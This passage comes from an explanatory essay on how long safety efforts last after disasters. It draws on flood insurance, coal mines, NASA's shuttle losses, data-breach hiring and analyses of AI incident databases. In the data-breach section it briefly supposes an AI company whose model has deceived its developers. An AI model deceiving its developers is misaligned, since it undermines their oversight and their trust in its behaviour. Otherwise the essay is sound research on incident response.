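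Counties with more disaster damage received more relief money but not significantly more preparedness money. This is close to a direct test of whether disasters lead to safety investment, but it compares damage and spending within the same three-year periods, so it could miss a slower response. A new kind of shock can also displace preparation for an old one. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to the government's shift in focus to terrorism after September 11, 2001.

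In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritise prevention and 20% relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

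People may vote differently from how they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. Voters passed 82% of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of legislature-referred measures on all subjects. Eleven measures are too few to make much of the difference, but the results show no sign that voters were unusually resistant to prevention. Some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, when support may have been at its highest. In a second survey in 2023, after concern about Covid-19 had declined, support for more prevention spending was 6.6 points lower than in the first, and support for more relief spending was 3.0 points lower. Most people still ranked prevention first.

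The two studies may be compatible. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, but real voters hear much more about relief than prevention because relief follows a newsworthy event. Voters may value prevention but fail to reward it because they do not know who paid for it. If so, publicity about prevention could give politicians more reason to fund it. Improving that incentive would be harder if voters were indifferent to prevention.

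### Building beside the Vltava

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examines where people founded 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic, before and after seven extreme floods on the Vltava between 1118 and 1845. It compares how high above the nearest watercourse people settled in the 25 years before a flood and in the generations after it.

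Fanta and colleagues found that for about 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements on higher ground. In the second generation, the average height of new settlements returned to about its pre-flood level, with no clear trend in the third and fourth. The researchers conclude that memory of the flood affected decisions only while eyewitnesses were alive, and that written chronicles were no substitute.

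The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests. The researchers used the rest of the country for comparison, and new settlements there moved uphill even more after the Vltava floods. They think this is because many of the same floods also struck other rivers. That is plausible, but it leaves the study without an unaffected comparison group. In a smaller sample with mapped flood zones, the share of new settlements inside those zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. Descendants may also have remembered the danger and decided that water for daily use or industry was worth the risk.

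Even if the explanation is right, only new decisions about where to build became riskier. A village that cautious founders had built uphill stayed there when their grandchildren began building closer to the river. A return to the water is also not inevitable. In *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States*, Qin and Voorheis (2026) found essentially no net migration to individual plots with flood risk in the present-day United States, although more people had been moving to neighbourhoods in floodplains.

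### Protections that survived

Some responses to disasters have lasted for generations. In 1933, California passed the Field Act a month after an earthquake wrecked schools in Long Beach. The act still requires the state to approve the design of public schools and oversee their construction. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch government spent decades building the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers. These cases are well known partly because they lasted, so they aren't evidence of how often responses last. *Learning from the 2017 Disasters to Create a Reliably Resilient US* (2018), a commentary by the American safe-homes group FLASH, describes a cycle in which disasters hold public attention temporarily and only "sometimes" lead to better building codes or stronger infrastructure.

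A building code has an advantage over insurance because it applies when someone builds, and the protection then stays in place. A school with a reinforced frame remains safer even if nobody in it has heard of the earthquake, whereas an insurance policy ends when the owner stops paying. But it is harder to get people to adopt durable protection. Rickard used Facebook friendships to study how households respond when people they know experience floods. Four years later, these households were about fourteen times as likely to have taken out insurance as to have raised their homes. Rickard describes the responses as highly persistent, which seems to conflict with the decline Gallagher found, but Gallagher also found that insurance take-up was still higher after four years.

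The American response to Hurricane Betsy in 1965 shows that an institution can last without providing the protection it was meant to provide. Louisiana's governor, John McKeithen, vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again, according to a Czech University of Life Sciences Prague article about the Vltava study. The disaster led to the creation of the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, which still exists. But the programme remained unable to enforce the comprehensive building-code and floodplain reforms that were central to the original bill, according to Knowles in *Troubled Waters*. Congress also authorised new levees for New Orleans after Betsy. When Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years later, the levees were still unfinished, and only 40% of residents in Orleans Parish, which covers the city, had flood insurance.

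### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison works best for safety measures that someone has to keep renewing. A company's monitoring budget is like a flood insurance policy because the cost recurs, the benefit is invisible in a good year, and the person deciding whether to renew it may not have been there for the last disaster. The television results suggest that companies with no incident of their own may still react to news of one elsewhere, whether or not they can learn much from it about their own systems. Politicians may face a similar incentive, since voters notice help for the victims of an AI incident more readily than spending on tests that would have prevented it.

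After a flood, homeowners can buy insurance or move uphill, and their government can build a levee, but there is no maker to hold responsible. An AI system has a developer who can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, and courts and regulators can pursue that developer long after the public has lost interest. Accidents involving technologies with identifiable makers or operators have sometimes led to lasting rules. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which the US Congress required oil tankers to adopt double hulls. The list is not a random sample, and AI Impacts did not study every case closely, so it does not establish that having someone to hold responsible usually makes a response last. A developer may also resist new rules because they cost money, and it controls much of the evidence about what went wrong.

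The hazard also changes much faster in AI. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk was constant from 1958 to 2007, which is consistent with official flood maps. Under that assumption, ignoring old floods is a mistake, but if the risk is changing, it makes sense to give recent years more weight. An AI safety manager who paid little attention to a five-year-old failure might be forgetting its lesson, or might have good reason to think that current models fail differently. A spike and decline after an AI incident would therefore be weaker evidence of incomplete memory than the same pattern in flood insurance. AI also has no equivalent of the 50 years of flood records from which to calculate how large the reaction should have been.

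Finally, AI incidents may come too often for the memory of them to fade. The extreme floods on the Vltava were between 61 and 224 years apart, whereas Hoffmann counted 279 additions to the AI Incident Database in less than a year. Frequent shocks can keep protection high even if the response to each one disappears. If insurance falls in a roughly straight line from Gallagher's 9% peak to zero after ten years, and the effects of separate floods add up, a community that flooded every six years would always have more policies than one that never flooded, by about 9% on average. This may not carry over to AI, because every flood in Gallagher's study was serious enough for a presidential declaration, while most AI incidents are small. A long series of minor failures could just as well teach people to ignore them.

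## What organisations do after accidents and data breaches

In American coal mining, the safety gains after a fatal accident lasted only about five years. That is shorter than the response of the homeowners in Gallagher's study, whose extra flood insurance had disappeared after about nine years, even though an organisation that causes an accident can usually change whatever it did wrong.

### Coal mines after a death

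*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in US coal mines between 1983 and 2006. The federal records covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. After a fatal accident, the chance of another one at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before.

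Therefore, none of the improvement remained at five years, but it was still valuable while it lasted. If the effect faded linearly between the second and fifth years, the mine avoided about three years' worth of its usual risk.

The 85% figure may depend on very few accidents. Madsen put the average at one fatal accident per mine every 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years, and an 85% reduction would mean six or seven fewer. The true numbers were probably higher, because mines that have had a fatal accident are likely to be larger or more dangerous than average.

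Madsen suggested that the effect faded because of staff turnover, which was 37% a year in the industry, but the data could not show the cause. If every miner were equally likely to leave, 40% of those present at the accident would still work at the mine after two years and 10% after five. In practice, some people stay for decades while others leave within months, so more of them probably remained.

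Minor accidents had a smaller effect, reducing the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7% for only a year. A fatal accident also reduced the chance of one at any other American mine by about 2.5% to 3%. This wider effect grew after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, before it too faded. Regulation may therefore have begun to make other mines safer just as safety efforts were easing at the mine that had the accident.

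In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) used quarterly records from 2000 to 2014 to study how disasters that killed at least five people affected other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, those mines had an 80% lower rate of deaths and an 18% lower rate of less severe accidents. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%. Inspectors did not become more active at these mines, so the owners seem to have reacted to something else, such as public anger or a new sense of the danger.

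The same researchers found a much weaker response when a death occurred at the mine itself. Less severe accidents fell by 14%, but severe ones did not change significantly, even though inspections increased. This is hard to reconcile with Madsen's 85%. The studies cover different years, and fatal accidents are so rare that both estimates are imprecise.

The additional safety after a disaster was expensive. Miners in the same state produced 11% less coal per hour, which Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued at $4.84 per hour worked. They valued the reduction in deaths and injuries at $1.93 per hour worked, using $6.5 million as the value of preventing one death. By their method, the benefits would have covered the cost only if preventing a death were worth about $17.7 million. Some of the later decline in safety might be a reasonable correction, although the miners who bear the risk might disagree.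 Owners are also tempted to relax safety because they pay for the lost production while much of the benefit goes to their workers.

### Drug companies that swing between safety and innovation

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that organisations move back and forth between safety and other goals. In their account, a serious error shifts a company's focus towards safety and away from efficiency or innovation. As the effect of the error fades, the company returns to its other goals, which eventually contributes to another error.

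They developed this theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on companies that had introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, which could mean withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get one approved, or having to add a prominent warning to a drug's label. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles about new clinical trials. This extra caution then declined.

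Patents and trials are imperfect measures of what managers care about. A company that fails to win approval for a drug may need more trials to apply again, whatever its attitude to safety, and the later decline in trials could mean that it had finished them. The evidence for a swing is stronger because patenting fell at the same time, but a company that has just lost an important product may also have less money for research.

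Polidoro said that no drug company in the sample excelled at safety and innovation at the same time. If that holds for AI, a frontier lab that promises to speed up both development and safety work after an incident may fall short on one of them. But a drug company's patents and safety trials are largely separate activities, whereas some AI safety research also makes models more useful, so the conflict may be less severe in AI.

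### Why a run of safe years weakens safety

New executives, reorganisations, pressure from investors and success can all end a period of caution. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, early success in preventing a repeat gives an organisation a false sense of security, just as the press and public are losing interest.

Serious accidents are too rare for managers to judge their safety effort by the accident record. For example, if a mine cuts its safety budget and the risk of a fatal accident doubles from one in 250 years to one in 125, it still has a 92% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 96% before the cut. Its managers save money every year and will most likely see no sign that they made a mistake. They would have been about as unlikely to see evidence that the old budget was worth the money if they had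 kept it.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, simulated this process. In their model, attention to safety grows after an error and erodes the rest of the time. Safety knowledge follows attention up and down with a delay, and the chance of an error depends on that knowledge:

chance of error = γ × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(K−χ)))]

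K is the organisation's safety knowledge, χ is a threshold, γ is the highest possible chance of an error, and p sets how sharply that chance changes near the threshold. With invented values of 10% for γ and 1 for p, an organisation four units above the threshold has a 0.18% chance of an error in each period. Losing one unit of knowledge raises this to 0.47%, which few managers would notice. Losing the last unit above the threshold raises it from 2.7% to 5%. Early cuts therefore look harmless, even though the same cut raises the risk much more once knowledge is close to the threshold.

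The simulation contains no new data, so it illustrates the theory without testing it. It also implies that careful organisations, because they make fewer errors, learn less from failure and have fewer reminders of why they are careful. Liu and Triantis cite a more encouraging result from Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study of orbital rocket launches, which found that what organisations learned from failures faded more slowly than what they learned from successes.

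### NASA from Challenger to Columbia

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a faulty joint in a booster rocket. It lost Columbia and another seven astronauts in February 2003, after a piece of foam damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened to NASA's response to the Challenger accident over the 17 years between the two.

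NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned the joint, and a White House committee later put the total cost of recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. A presidential commission called for a new, independent and adequately staffed safety office at headquarters, with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The office therefore lacked full independence from the start, and the later decline began from a weaker position than the commission had intended.

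NASA's budget stopped growing in the 1990s, while the agency took on the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the station had to come from the human space flight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that category. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

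Most of the savings came from cutting staff:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they do not show how many safety jobs disappeared. NASA also handed some safety oversight to contractors, which made the judgement of its own experts more important when their numbers were falling fastest.

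Part of the reduction may have been justified, because NASA flew 37 shuttle missions in the five financial years to 1997 and only 23 in the next five. But the shuttle needed a large permanent workforce however often it flew, and an ageing vehicle needs more maintenance. NASA also postponed safety upgrades because nobody had decided how long the shuttle would stay in service.

NASA's leaders did not think they were trading safety for money. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency from 1992 to 2001, said in 1994 that warnings about the effect of cuts on shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". In September 2001, another senior official told Congress that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

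NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. In 1989 a congressional research office had estimated that between 97% and 99% of flights would succeed. At 99%, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was 42%, and at 98% it was still 17%. An expert committee also warned in 1990 that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years. "Forgetting" may therefore be a misleading word for what happened, because people knew about the risk but those who controlled the budget had other priorities.

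The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that by 2003 several problems from before the Challenger accident had returned, including pressure to keep to the schedule and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly. It also found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, although NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem.

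The technical repair lasted much better than the organisational changes. Like California's reinforced schools, the redesigned joint stayed in place without a yearly decision to keep it, and it did not cause the second accident. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the Board did not trust renewed vigilance alone to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It wanted an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, so that the people responsible for the launch schedule would no longer decide how much risk was acceptable.

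Researchers chose NASA because it failed twice, so this one case cannot show how often organisations relapse. The US nuclear industry's response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for example, lasted much longer.

### Who companies hire after a data breach

Data breaches are probably a closer match to AI incidents than mine or shuttle accidents are. Both involve private technology companies, outsiders can rarely check whether the company has fixed the problem, and much of the harm falls on customers. However, computer security is an established profession with many standard remedies, so a company that has lost customer records can hire people who know what to do. An AI company whose model has deceived its developers may not be able to find anyone with the equivalent knowledge.

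The financial pressure to improve after a breach is often weak. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) reviews research in which listed companies typically lost only about 0.3% of their share value, and only briefly. Companies can reduce this loss by announcing a breach when the press is busy with other news. Another study the paper cites estimated that the median company lost $347 million in market value under normal conditions but $85 million when there was unusually heavy competing news.

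Bana and colleagues studied whether breached companies hire people to fix the problem or to manage its consequences. They classed cybersecurity hiring as "substantive" and hiring in law and public relations as "symbolic", though a lawyer who makes a company comply with privacy law may also protect its customers. They combined about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 with public records of breaches. The combined data covered 1,435 organisations that had suffered a breach and 87,628 that had not.

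A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The table gives the average monthly number of advertisements per breached organisation.

| Type of job | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 3.7 | 4.9 | +31% |
| Law and public relations | 0.71 | 0.86 | +21% |
| All jobs | 164 | 207 | +26% |

Security advertisements rose by 31%, but advertisements of all kinds rose by 26%, so most of the apparent response was general growth. The researchers therefore compared the change at each breached organisation with the change at organisations without a breach, after adjusting for yearly trends and seasonal patterns in each industry.

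On this measure, a breach made an organisation 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month. This effect is small compared with the 25% of months in which breached organisations advertised such jobs on average. The chance of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by the same amount. A breach also led to about 0.4 more cybersecurity advertisements a month, but no clear increase in the number of legal and public relations advertisements.

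Both responses took about three months to appear. An earlier version of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that companies hired public relations staff sooner than security staff. The 2022 version groups public relations staff with legal staff, which may hide that difference.

Two checks suggest that the breaches caused the security hiring. After a breach, advertisements for unrelated jobs did not rise significantly compared with those of other organisations. Security advertisements also did not rise significantly after an organisation lost paper files or portable devices, whereas the theft of digital data raised the chance of a security advertisement by 3.6 percentage points.

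After breaches that drew heavy news coverage, the chance that a company advertised a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points, while the chance for legal and public relations jobs did not change significantly. Breaches that prompted many Google searches had a similar effect. Breaches exposing over a million records drew more coverage, but among smaller ones size had little correlation with coverage. Even a short spike in attention may therefore affect what kind of response a company chooses.

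The study cannot show whether the response lasted, because it follows organisations for only six months after a breach. Security hiring was stronger in the second three months than in the first, so it may have peaked after the period studied.

### Spending before or after a breach, by choice or under pressure

Even a response that lasts may do less good than the same money spent earlier. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security measures that American healthcare organisations adopted before a breach with those adopted in reaction to one. The data covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of an event, here a security failure.

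Organisations that invested before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested afterwards. Johnson explains in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that the early investments were also more cost-effective once the costs of disclosing breaches and running security programmes are included.

This does not prove that the timing of the investment made the difference. Hospitals that buy security before they have to may also have better managers and more careful staff. Those that invest after a breach already had something wrong, and they may remain more vulnerable whatever they buy. A stronger test would compare similar hospitals that invested at different times for reasons unrelated to their own security.

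Kwon and Johnson also found that early investments did less good when external pressure prompted them than when organisations made them voluntarily. This complicates the case for binding rules, since a company that spends only because it must may choose the cheapest measure that satisfies an inspector. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) describe a similar problem in American hospitals, some of which adopted security technology more for appearance than for use. Bana and colleagues compare this to putting up an alarm company's sticker without installing the alarm.

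Compulsory spending may still help despite this result, because an organisation that would have spent nothing may be safer with a poorly chosen safeguard than with none. For AI, the result implies that a regulator should check what companies' safety measures achieve as well as what they cost.

### How to test the same question for AI incidents

Researchers could adapt the breach study to AI incidents. For each company, they would take the first serious incident from an incident database and collect the company's job advertisements from at least a year before it to five years after. Advertisements for people who test models, monitor them or study how to control them would count as substantive hiring, and those for lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff as symbolic.

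Hiring for sales and office jobs would help show whether a company was growing overall. Measuring news coverage of each incident would show whether publicity still shifts hiring towards safety, and whether that shift outlasts the coverage. Comparing affected and unaffected companies at the peak, after two years and after five years would show how much of the shift remained.

A similar study of AI incidents would have to include many companies that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and carmakers, because there are too few frontier labs. The main estimate in the breach study had a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With only 20 affected companies and similar data, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, so researchers could reliably detect only effects much larger than the 2.1 points found in the breach study. A frontier lab may also advertise safety jobs every month, so researchers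 would have to count the lab's safety job adverts instead of recording whether there were any.

Job advertisements alone would miss people who leave. A company might advertise 20 safety jobs after an incident while 25 of its existing safety staff resign, and the study would record this as a strong response. Public career profiles could help correct this, since many people list their employer and job title with dates. They would also show whether those who worked through the incident were still there five years later, which would help test Madsen's explanation that organisations forget because the witnesses leave.

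## What AI incident databases record

Researchers who study how organisations respond to AI incidents usually take their list of incidents from a public database compiled mostly from news reports. Three such databases are widely used, and all of them contain far more about how incidents came to public attention than about what anyone did a year later.

### Where the entries come from

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor started the database, modelled on aviation safety records, hoping developers would learn from one another's failures. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, works similarly.

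The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI software then selects the events that count as AI incidents or hazards and summarizes each one.

| Database | Who chooses the entries | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from public submissions and their own research | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
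| AIAAIC | Editors, from public submissions | More than 2,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | About 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |

The OECD monitor is much larger partly because its software applies the label "hazard" broadly. In June 2026 it listed a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot swimmers in difficulty. Nobody had been hurt, but the software classed the system as a hazard because harm could follow if it failed. In November the monitor listed a lawsuit by advocacy groups against five AI companies as an incident, because the complaint described earlier harms. Researchers studying responses to incidents have to watch for such entries, because the monitor counted a response to old incidents as a new incident.

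Human editors distort the counts in a different way. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that, after seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election there, Atherton deliberately searched local news for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Other additions were years old, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. Hoffmann's count of 279 additions in 2025 therefore partly reflects how much research the editors did, and researchers tracing an attention spike should use the date of the event, not the date of the entry.

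Most entries also have little to do with frontier labs' safety budgets. The two largest groups among the 148 were scams and impersonation (27 entries) and political influence operations (25). The people responsible for those are often fraudsters or propagandists, who have no safety staff. Only 11 entries concerned AI agents, cybersecurity and similar operational misuse, the group closest to the Hugging Face incident.

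### Why a count of news stories is not a count of harm

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate three reasons why the number of reported incidents can rise. AI systems may cause more harm per use, people may use them more, or the press may report a larger share of the harm. Only the first means that the systems have become more dangerous.

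The databases can also add to the attention they measure. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". A deepfake is a fake image, video or recording of a real person made with AI. Four days later, the Guardian reported on the post under a headline that called it a study. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) have since noted that many of their new entries are deepfake scams because the press covers these scams heavily. A database can therefore prompt news coverage that leads to further entries.

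Incident counts also don't show how much attention each incident received. The AI Incident Database groups all reports of one event together, so a fatal crash with 50 articles and a minor fault with one article both add one to the monthly total. In the data Abraham and colleagues used, self-driving incidents averaged 7.5 reports each and deepfake incidents averaged 3.8. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of an attention spike, though the number of incidents is more useful for checking whether a type of failure keeps happening.

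### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

California offers a rare chance to compare news reports with official records. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which the press covered in 565 reports between July 2014 and February 2025.

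The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly related. From January 2019, when the records began to overlap, the news-based one contained at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

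Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases that they adapted from the monitoring of epidemics. These range from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a stage at which incidents are rare because safeguards work. They did this separately for each record and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

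The records agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so κ was 0.062. Perfect agreement would be 1.

Sparse news coverage accounts for much of this mismatch. The press reported no incidents in more than half of the months, and those months could never match because the state's record never falls into the "no known incidents" phase. In months with at least one reported incident, the two records agreed about a third of the time. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period of 74 months.

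The sources also cover different events. The state's records include minor bumps that no journalist would write about, while the news-based record includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. The correlation would therefore likely be low even if every journalist did an excellent job. But because it is low, a researcher cannot use the database to tell whether self-driving cars in California were crashing more or less often.

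Reading the entries was more informative than counting them. Abraham and colleagues excluded Teslas and incidents outside California, then looked for signs that a company had begun or ended a large deployment. They identified Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. They presented this as evidence that experts can learn things from incident reports that statistical methods miss. But this was not a blind test, because they already knew the industry's history and had seen California's figures.

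### What changed after crashes and new rules

News-based counts might still show how quickly a crisis passes. According to Abraham and colleagues, the number of recorded self-driving incidents grew rapidly after the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both times it returned to baseline within 6 to 12 months. They attribute the recovery to pressure on the companies from regulators, courts and the public.

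The recovery has other possible explanations. Uber stopped its tests within days of the 2018 crash, so fewer cars were on the road to have accidents. Journalists may also have stopped looking for similar stories. Because the usual level was less than one incident a month, a return to baseline sometimes meant only that the press reported one or two fewer incidents.

A more formal test in the paper's appendix gives much weaker support to the idea of a crisis followed by a recovery. Abraham and colleagues chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight actions by regulators, three company decisions and three new deployments. They compared the average level of reported incidents in the six months before and after each event. They expressed the change in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how much the monthly figures usually vary.

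| Event | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|
| Fatal Tesla crash, May 2016 | +0.84σ |
| First federal policy on self-driving cars, September 2016 | −1.17σ |
| Second federal policy, September 2017 | +1.97σ |
| Fatal Uber crash and suspension of tests, March 2018 | −0.68σ |
| Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco, March 2022 | +0.37σ |
| Cruise's suspension of its service, October 2023 | +0.37σ |

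None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Abraham and colleagues expected nine of the events to increase reported incidents and eight to reduce them, but reported incidents moved in the expected direction after only three events in each group. The six-month average was lower after the 2018 crash than before it, which is hard to see as a spike.

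The tests could detect only very large effects, so the lack of significant results does not mean that the events had no effect. Given the usual variation in these data, an event would have had to change the number of incidents by about 1.1 a month to pass an ordinary significance test, and the long-run average was only about 0.6. The correction for multiple tests raised the threshold further.

More importantly, these tests track reported incidents, not spending. A company could have doubled its safety staff after a crash, or cut it during a quiet period, without changing the number of incidents in the news. The 6-to-12-month figure therefore can't be compared with the five years for which coal mines stayed safer after a death, or the nine years for which Gallagher could detect extra flood insurance, because those figures describe what people did to protect themselves and others.

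The news record can be misleading. An analyst with only news data might have concluded that Cruise's suspension failed, because reported incidents rose slightly in the six months afterwards. They rose because the press was paying close attention to the company. Over the same period, Cruise's collision reports to the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, because its cars were no longer on the road.

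### Deepfakes and TikTok's 2020 policy

No official record of deepfakes exists, so Abraham and colleagues built a statistical baseline for them. They began with 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as a stand-in for how widely people used the technology. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month and compared that with the number reported.

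Deepfake incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean over the remaining 43 months of data. Abraham and colleagues describe this as an irreversible shift. Deepfakes did not go through a crisis and recovery as self-driving cars did.

The appendix makes the 43 months look less uniform. When the researchers let their method divide the data more finely, it found five periods instead of three:

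| Period | Incidents per month | Level compared with the long-run mean |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05σ |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01σ |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05σ |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69σ |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05σ |

Adjusted for the popularity of deepfake programs on GitHub, the incident level was clearly elevated in only 25 of the 43 months. In the last period the press reported more incidents than ever, but the adjusted level was back near the mean because the programs had become much more popular. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per user had really returned to normal. GitHub popularity is a rough measure of how many people use deepfake tools, since many people who admire a program there never run it, and many who make deepfakes use commercial services.

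The researchers also tested 22 laws, company policies and international agreements against the same measure, comparing the three months before and after each. The most favourable result followed TikTok's August 2020 update to its policy on manipulated media, when the adjusted level fell by a statistically significant 1.78σ. The EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that governments signed at a 2023 summit, had no detectable effect. Abraham and colleagues infer that interventions work when they go through a company that controls a platform, and fail when they cannot reach the anonymous people who make deepfakes.

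That theory is plausible, but the TikTok result only weakly supports it. Journalists reported only about one deepfake incident every three or four months in 2020, so each side of the comparison probably contains about one incident. In the five-period division, the quiet spell also starts in July, a month before TikTok acted. When Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection, the same test showed a significant rise of 1.77σ. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have led people to discover more deepfakes, but it seems at least as likely that one or two incidents were enough to move the measure that far in either direction.

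Even if TikTok's policy did reduce incidents, the figures don't show whether the benefit lasted. The adjusted level was above the long-run mean again by March 2022, 19 months later. But by then more people could make convincing deepfakes, so the policy may still have been preventing some from spreading. As with the self-driving tests, the data don't record how much TikTok spent enforcing its policy or whether it kept doing so.

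### Themes that gain and lose coverage

Researchers can also use the databases to follow a whole type of harm over time. The OECD's 14 themes include synthetic media, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Coverage of some themes rose and fell instead of steadily growing or shrinking.

This intermittent pattern resembles the occasional revivals at the end of Downs's issue-attention cycle. It also means that short follow-up periods can mislead analysts, who might mistake a lull for the end of interest or a revival for sustained interest.

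A theme's share of entries can fall without its coverage falling. The monitor's total number of entries grew by 18% between the end of June and mid-November 2026, so a theme that made up 10% of entries at the start of that period and 9% at the end would have grown from about 1,610 entries to about 1,710. Similarly, the OECD reports that AI incidents as a whole have become a smaller part of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention than before.

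Both measures matter for safety investment. Lawmakers have limited time, so they may give a theme lower priority when its share of coverage falls, even if journalists write about it as much as ever. But a company facing lawsuits over child safety has to deal with each new case, whatever else is in the news.

### How organisations respond, according to the press

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) studies responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from all three databases, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted any action the article described and assigned it to one or more categories. It classified 6,893 entries, or 71%.

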